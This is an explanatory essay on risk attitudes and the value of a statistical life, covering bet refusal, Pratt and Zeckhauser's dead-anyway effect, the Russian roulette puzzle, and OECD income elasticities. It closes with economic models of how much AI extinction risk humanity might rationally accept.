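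Researchers can better test the effects of real poverty by giving people money. Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial in Liberia in which about half of 473 poor people received $200, around three months' income. Recipients did slightly better on cognitive tests, by 0.13 standard deviations after a few weeks and 0.08 after a year. These effects are about a third and a quarter of the size that earlier, non-randomised research had suggested, and are too uncertain to rule out no effect. By contrast, when Supreet Kaur and colleagues paid some Indian factory workers part of their wages early, the workers' output rose by about 7%, mostly among the poorer ones, and they made fewer careless mistakes. Money worries probably do distract people at work, but the very large effects found in the mall study now look doubtful.

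None of these studies tested whether people misjudged the odds of a bet. A distracted person could overestimate a danger as easily as underestimate it, so even a large effect on attention would not show whether poverty makes a risk look bigger or smaller.

### What would change her mind?

The table shows four women with logarithmic utility who all refuse the investment that gains 12,000 or loses 10,000. The last two columns show what each would do if good evidence persuaded her that the chance of a gain was 55%, or if she kept her present belief but owned 1,000,000.

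| Owns | Chance of a gain, in her view | Chance she needs | If persuaded it is 55% | If she owned 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 55% | 60% | Refuses | Accepts |
| 1,000,000 | 40% | 46% | Accepts | Refuses |
| 100,000 | 47% | 48% | Accepts | Accepts |
| 20,000 | 40% | 60% | Refuses | Refuses |

An observer who saw only the four refusals could not tell these women apart. A financial adviser who thought they had all misunderstood the odds would persuade the second and third, but he would be wrong about the first, who already agrees with him about the odds. The fourth would need both better odds and more money.

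To find out why someone refuses a bet, it helps to ask her what she thinks the chance of success is and what chance she would need to accept. If her two answers are far apart, it helps to ask where her estimate comes from. She may have better or worse information than the person offering the bet, or the odds may be different for her. For example, an experienced cook and a beginner can both be right when they give different chances of success for the same restaurant.

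Two other useful questions are what would happen to her if the investment failed and whether she would take a smaller share. The first woman should accept half, because she can afford to lose 5,000 at those odds. The second should refuse any share, because at 40% she would expect to lose money on it. Someone who strongly dislikes losses might refuse a small share even if she thought the odds were good, so her answer about a smaller share is useful only alongside her estimate of the odds.

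## How do personal stakes change when the bet is on one's life?

A bet on one's life differs from the earlier examples because someone who loses it dies and can't use the money they have left. Richer people accept larger money bets, but they should demand more money than poorer people to accept the same risk of dying. Someone who will probably die soon can reasonably pay a large sum for a slightly better chance of living.

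### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay 500 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay 5 million, and on average one fewer would die. Economists call this 5 million the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying, and it doesn't put a price on any particular person.

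To see what determines it, suppose a woman owns w and has a probability p of dying. Her utility is a(w) if she lives and d(w) if she dies and leaves w behind, so her expected utility is (1 − p) × a(w) + p × d(w). Lowering her chance of death by a small amount r adds r × (a(w) − d(w)). Paying m for this costs her about m × ((1 − p) × a'(w) + p × d'(w)). The most she should pay makes the two equal, so the value of a statistical life is

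m/r = (a(w) − d(w)) / ((1 − p) × a'(w) + p × d'(w)).

A person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in her risk of death, per unit of risk, is the utility gap between living and dying divided by the expected marginal utility of money. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, note that both parts change with wealth. If money is worth more to her alive than dead, the gap grows as she gets richer, and each unit she pays matters less.

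The table assumes that a living person's utility is the logarithm of wealth and that death has a utility of 0, whatever she leaves behind. The last column is for the earlier coin flip, which wins 12,000 or loses 10,000.

| Owns | Value of a statistical life | Payment she demands for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 198,000 | 20 | Refuses |
| 100,000 | 1,151,000 | 115 | Accepts |
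| 1,000,000 | 13,816,000 | 1,383 | Accepts |

The richest woman takes more risks with money and fewer with her life, and the same curve explains both. She accepts the flip because losing 10,000 hardly matters to her. A small payment hardly matters to her either, so she would need a large one to risk her life. The poorest woman might take a dangerous job for a small rise in pay because the money matters more to her, even if she doesn't like danger.

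### Dead anyway

The formula also implies that a person in greater danger should pay more for the same small improvement in her chances. A payment costs her nothing if she dies, assuming she has no use for money after death. Pratt and Zeckhauser called this the "dead-anyway" effect. With 100,000 and a 50% chance of dying, the woman in the table has a value of a statistical life of about 2.3 million, twice the usual figure. With a 90% chance of dying, it is 11.5 million. It may therefore be rational for someone with a fatal disease to spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure.

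At ordinary levels of risk, a person's current chance of dying has very little effect on the value per statistical life. A 1% chance of dying raises it by only about 1%. Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the Value Per Statistical Life Between Populations*, also expects the effect to be negligible, although he describes it as lowering the value rather than raising it.

The "high-payment" effect, as Pratt and Zeckhauser called it, can also outweigh the dead-anyway effect. A person who buys a large reduction in risk gets poorer as she pays, so each further dollar becomes harder to give up. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a risk expected to cause 0.1 deaths, but few individuals would pay that much if they faced the whole risk, a 10% chance of death, alone.

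Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrated the two effects with people who each own 50 and have a utility of 10 + 5 ln w if they live and ln w if they die, where w is wealth. The next table uses these functions to compare one person facing certain death with 100 people who each face a 1% chance of dying, so one death is expected in both cases.

| Share of the risk removed | Lives saved on average | One person would pay | 100 people together would pay |
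|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.1 | 42 | 26 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 48 | 64 |

The doomed person offers more for the smaller improvement than all 100 people together, but he has almost nothing left to offer for the larger one.

This matters for public spending, because societies often spend more on rescuing people in known danger than on preventing the same number of deaths among strangers. Pratt and Zeckhauser quote the economist Thomas Schelling's example of donors who send plenty of money for a six-year-old girl's operation but ignore the extra deaths that would follow from neglecting the state's hospitals. Sympathy probably explains much of this, but even without it, a dying patient would offer more than a healthy person for each unit of risk reduction.

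Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a government should not copy that patient's willingness to pay, because it is spending other people's money, which hasn't lost its value. They ask what people would agree to before knowing who would be in danger. If everyone had the same wealth, and every life saved were equally long and good, people would choose to save as many lives as possible for the money.

The effect also depends on gaps in insurance. A woman with no heirs would like to trade the money she would leave behind for more money if she lives, which is roughly what an annuity offers. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, object that the original explanation assumes such contracts don't exist. Pratt and Zeckhauser accept that the effect disappears if people can buy complete, fairly priced insurance before they learn how much danger they are in. Few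 people can do that in practice.

### How much to remove a bullet?

Richard Zeckhauser devised a puzzle about Russian roulette, which Kahneman and Tversky discussed in 1979. A man has to fire a six-chamber revolver at his own head. How much should he pay to remove one bullet if the gun contains four, and if it contains only one? In both cases, removing a bullet lowers his chance of dying by the same amount, one in six. Most people feel that removing the only bullet is worth more.

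Suppose a man playing Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver can pay to have one bullet removed, and has no use for money after death. If there are four bullets, removing one raises his chance of surviving from 1/3 to 1/2, so he should be willing to pay up to the amount that would reduce his utility if he lives to two thirds of what it was. If there is only one bullet, removing it raises his chance from 5/6 to 1, so he should be willing to pay only up to the amount that would reduce that utility to five sixths. He should therefore be willing to pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only one.

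In a second version, the gun contains two bullets and he can pay to remove both. Many people would pay more for this than to remove one bullet of four, but the theory implies that the two removals are worth the same. *Another Rationality Test* (Landsburg, 2011) sets out the argument step by step.

1. Removing both of two bullets from a six-chamber gun eliminates a one in three chance of death. So does removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun, and the man should pay the same for each.
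2. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will execute him first, and he plays with the three-chamber gun only if he is spared. If he is executed, the payment makes no difference to him. If he is spared, he is back in the previous case, so he should still pay the same.
3. His chance of death in that situation is 2/3, and removing the bullet lowers it to 1/2. These are the same odds as removing one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun.

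The answer changes if he wants to leave money to his family. The next table gives the most he should pay if he owns 100,000 and has logarithmic utility while alive. In every column, the difference in utility between living and dying is the same before he pays anything.

| What he removes | Money is worthless to him after death | Money matters equally, alive or dead | Money matters twice as much after death |
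|---|---|---|---|
| One of four bullets | 97,800 | 85,300 | 72,200 |
| The only bullet | 85,300 | 85,300 | 85,300 |
| Both of two bullets | 97,800 | 97,800 | 97,800 |

If his family would need the money after his death as much as he would need it alive, he should pay the same to remove one of four bullets as to remove the only one. If his family depends on his earnings and would need the money more without him, he should pay less to remove one of four, as most people's intuition suggests. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention life insurance as a possible sign that some earners think their families would need money more after their death, though tax advantages might also explain why they buy it.

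But the puzzle rules out heirs, so concern for them can't fully justify the intuition. Anyone who still disagrees has to reject one of Landsburg's steps, and the second is the most open to doubt. It relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that mixing two options with the same third outcome shouldn't change which one a person prefers. *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a short online essay, defends the intuition by appealing to regret. A man who dies after refusing to pay enough to empty the gun could have avoided death by paying more, whereas a man with four bullets in the gun could die whatever he pays. The first man won't be alive to regret his mistake, but he may reasonably dread making it while he decides.

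### How fast does the value rise with income?

Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, or from what people say they would pay for safety. The OECD recently analysed 277 studies with more than 4,000 estimates. *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* recommends $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world as a whole.

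It also recommends an income elasticity of 1, so that the value of a statistical life is half as high in a country with half the income. Because the right figure is uncertain, it suggests also testing 0.5 for richer countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, analysed surveys and found an elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Wage studies show a similar divide, about 0.5 in the United States and 1.1 elsewhere.

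The choice of elasticity makes a large difference when analysts estimate the value per statistical life for a country with few studies. If average income is a tenth of the American level, an elasticity of 1 turns the American value of $8.5 million into $850,000, while 1.5 turns it into about $270,000. Someone who earns $8,000 a year for 40 years earns $320,000, so the lower figure would value her life at less than her future pay. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, warn that this contradicts the theory and suggest future income or consumption as a minimum.

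The low elasticities in rich countries are also hard to reconcile with how people treat money bets. If death has a utility of 0 and is unlikely, the elasticity equals relative risk aversion plus a positive amount. A woman with a relative risk aversion of 2 should therefore value her safety at least four times as highly when she becomes twice as rich. In *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, Kaplow calls it an anomaly that estimates of relative risk aversion, mostly from financial markets, are above 1, while elasticities from labour and product markets are only 0.5 to 0.6.

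This may be partly because many studies compare different workers, who may also differ in their taste for danger or their ability to avoid it. Hammitt and Robinson report that research on long-term economic growth, which follows populations as they get richer, supports elasticities above 1. That fits the theory better, although safety technology and public attitudes also change as countries get richer.

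### Should the rich and the poor have the same value?

Suppose a safety measure would lower everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and cost 100 per person. The measure is worth about 20 to a woman with 20,000 and about 1,380 to a millionaire. If each has to pay 100, the poorer woman ends up worse off, because she has more urgent uses for the money. Using the millionaire's value for both would force her to buy safety she doesn't want at that price.

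But if somebody else pays, the low value she puts on her own safety is a bad reason to leave her unprotected. That value partly reflects how badly she needs money, and is weak evidence of how much she wants to live. An official who relied on it could also justify putting every toxic waste dump in a poor neighbourhood.

Pratt and Zeckhauser propose, as a compromise, multiplying each person's willingness to pay by the expected marginal utility of money to that person. This reduces the millionaire's value in the earlier table from 70 times that of the woman with 20,000 to about 1.4 times. They would keep the remaining difference because they think wealth makes life better and that people who didn't yet know their future wealth would agree to count it. Many people would reject even this difference because they think a government should protect its citizens equally. The correction also requires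 comparing different people's utilities, which we can't do from their choices alone.

By default, the OECD uses different values for countries with different incomes, but it accepts a single value for a group such as the European Union or for a shared problem such as air pollution. In *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, Cameron objects to searching for one number because a single number makes it harder to see who gains and who loses from a policy. It seems best to report those gains and losses separately and say who pays, since a low value can be a good reason not to charge a poor person for safety without being a good reason to deny it to her when others pay.

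### Fewer years to lose

An older person has fewer years to lose, but also fewer years to spend her money. Suppose a retired woman has 200,000 in savings and no other income, and her utility each year is the logarithm of what she spends. If she expects to live another 40 years, her value of a statistical life is about 1.7 million. If she expects to live only ten, she can spend four times as much each year, and the value is about 2.0 million. If instead of savings she has an income of 20,000 a year for life and can't save or borrow, the value is 7.9 million with 40 years left and 2.0 million with ten.

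Age can raise or lower the value of reducing a person's risk of death, depending on their finances. Hammitt also considers the effects of life expectancy and health ambiguous in theory. The OECD recommends not adjusting the value for age, whether for children or for old people, because the evidence isn't strong enough.

The number of years a person has left matters more clearly when a risky treatment could add to them. A patient who will die within months may accept an operation that has a 30% chance of killing her if success would give her another 20 years. A healthy person with 40 years ahead of her should refuse the same operation.

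### When everybody's life is at stake

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, applies the value of life to a bet that all of humanity would take together. Artificial intelligence makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. People should keep using the technology until this multiple rises to 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years and a 55-fold increase in consumption, so people should accept a 33% total chance of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a 57% increase in consumption is enough, and the acceptable total risk falls to 4%. With a relative risk aversion of 3, it falls to 2%. If the yearly risk were 2%, people with any of these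 levels of risk aversion should not use the technology at all.

The acceptable risk falls so quickly because the more curved utility functions have an upper limit. In a second model, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7% when relative risk aversion is 2, and under 3% when it is 3. Jones adds that poorer people should be more willing to take the gamble, since extra consumption would improve their lives more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction. With more curvature, the planner would either not build the technology or give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

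Longer lives change Jones's results much more than extra money does. If the technology also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk in his second model would rise to between 26% and 29% for the two more cautious curves. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that success would give them 1,400. If they only want to maximize their life expectancy, they should accept any risk of death below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

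People may value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth, and Bostrom grants that few would accept an even chance of doubling their remaining life or dying at once. He takes a figure of 0.26 for relative risk aversion over years of life from health economics, which lowers the highest acceptable risk of death in his simple model only to about 93%. A figure of 0.8 lowers it to 51%. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how people value very long lives, which nobody has experienced.

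Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want to take the risk sooner than others. Suppose the bet carries a 20% risk of death now but would carry a 10% risk in five years. A young woman with a 0.1% yearly chance of dying from other causes would raise her chance of reaching the long life from 80% to 90% by waiting. An old man with a 10% yearly chance of dying from other causes would lower his from 80% to 53%.

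But old people don't necessarily feel that they have little to lose. Bostrom himself cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Old people may also want their grandchildren to grow up. Bostrom replies that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, so these wishes might roughly cancel out.

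People who also care about generations not yet born have more to lose from extinction than their own lives. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that people can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related objection in *Full speed ahead!*, criticising Bostrom for leaving out future generations and ignoring what people actually want. He expects that most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in return for a thousand-year life, though he offers this as an impression and cites no survey.

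Häggström also objects that Bostrom never discusses consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a dying patient who chooses an operation risks only her own life, while the old man who prefers not to wait would also be risking the young woman's. Bostrom's argument therefore gives people with few years left a reason to want the gamble, but not the right to take it for everyone else. Bostrom did limit his analysis to people alive today, and when he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that the best timing overall would depend on other important factors.
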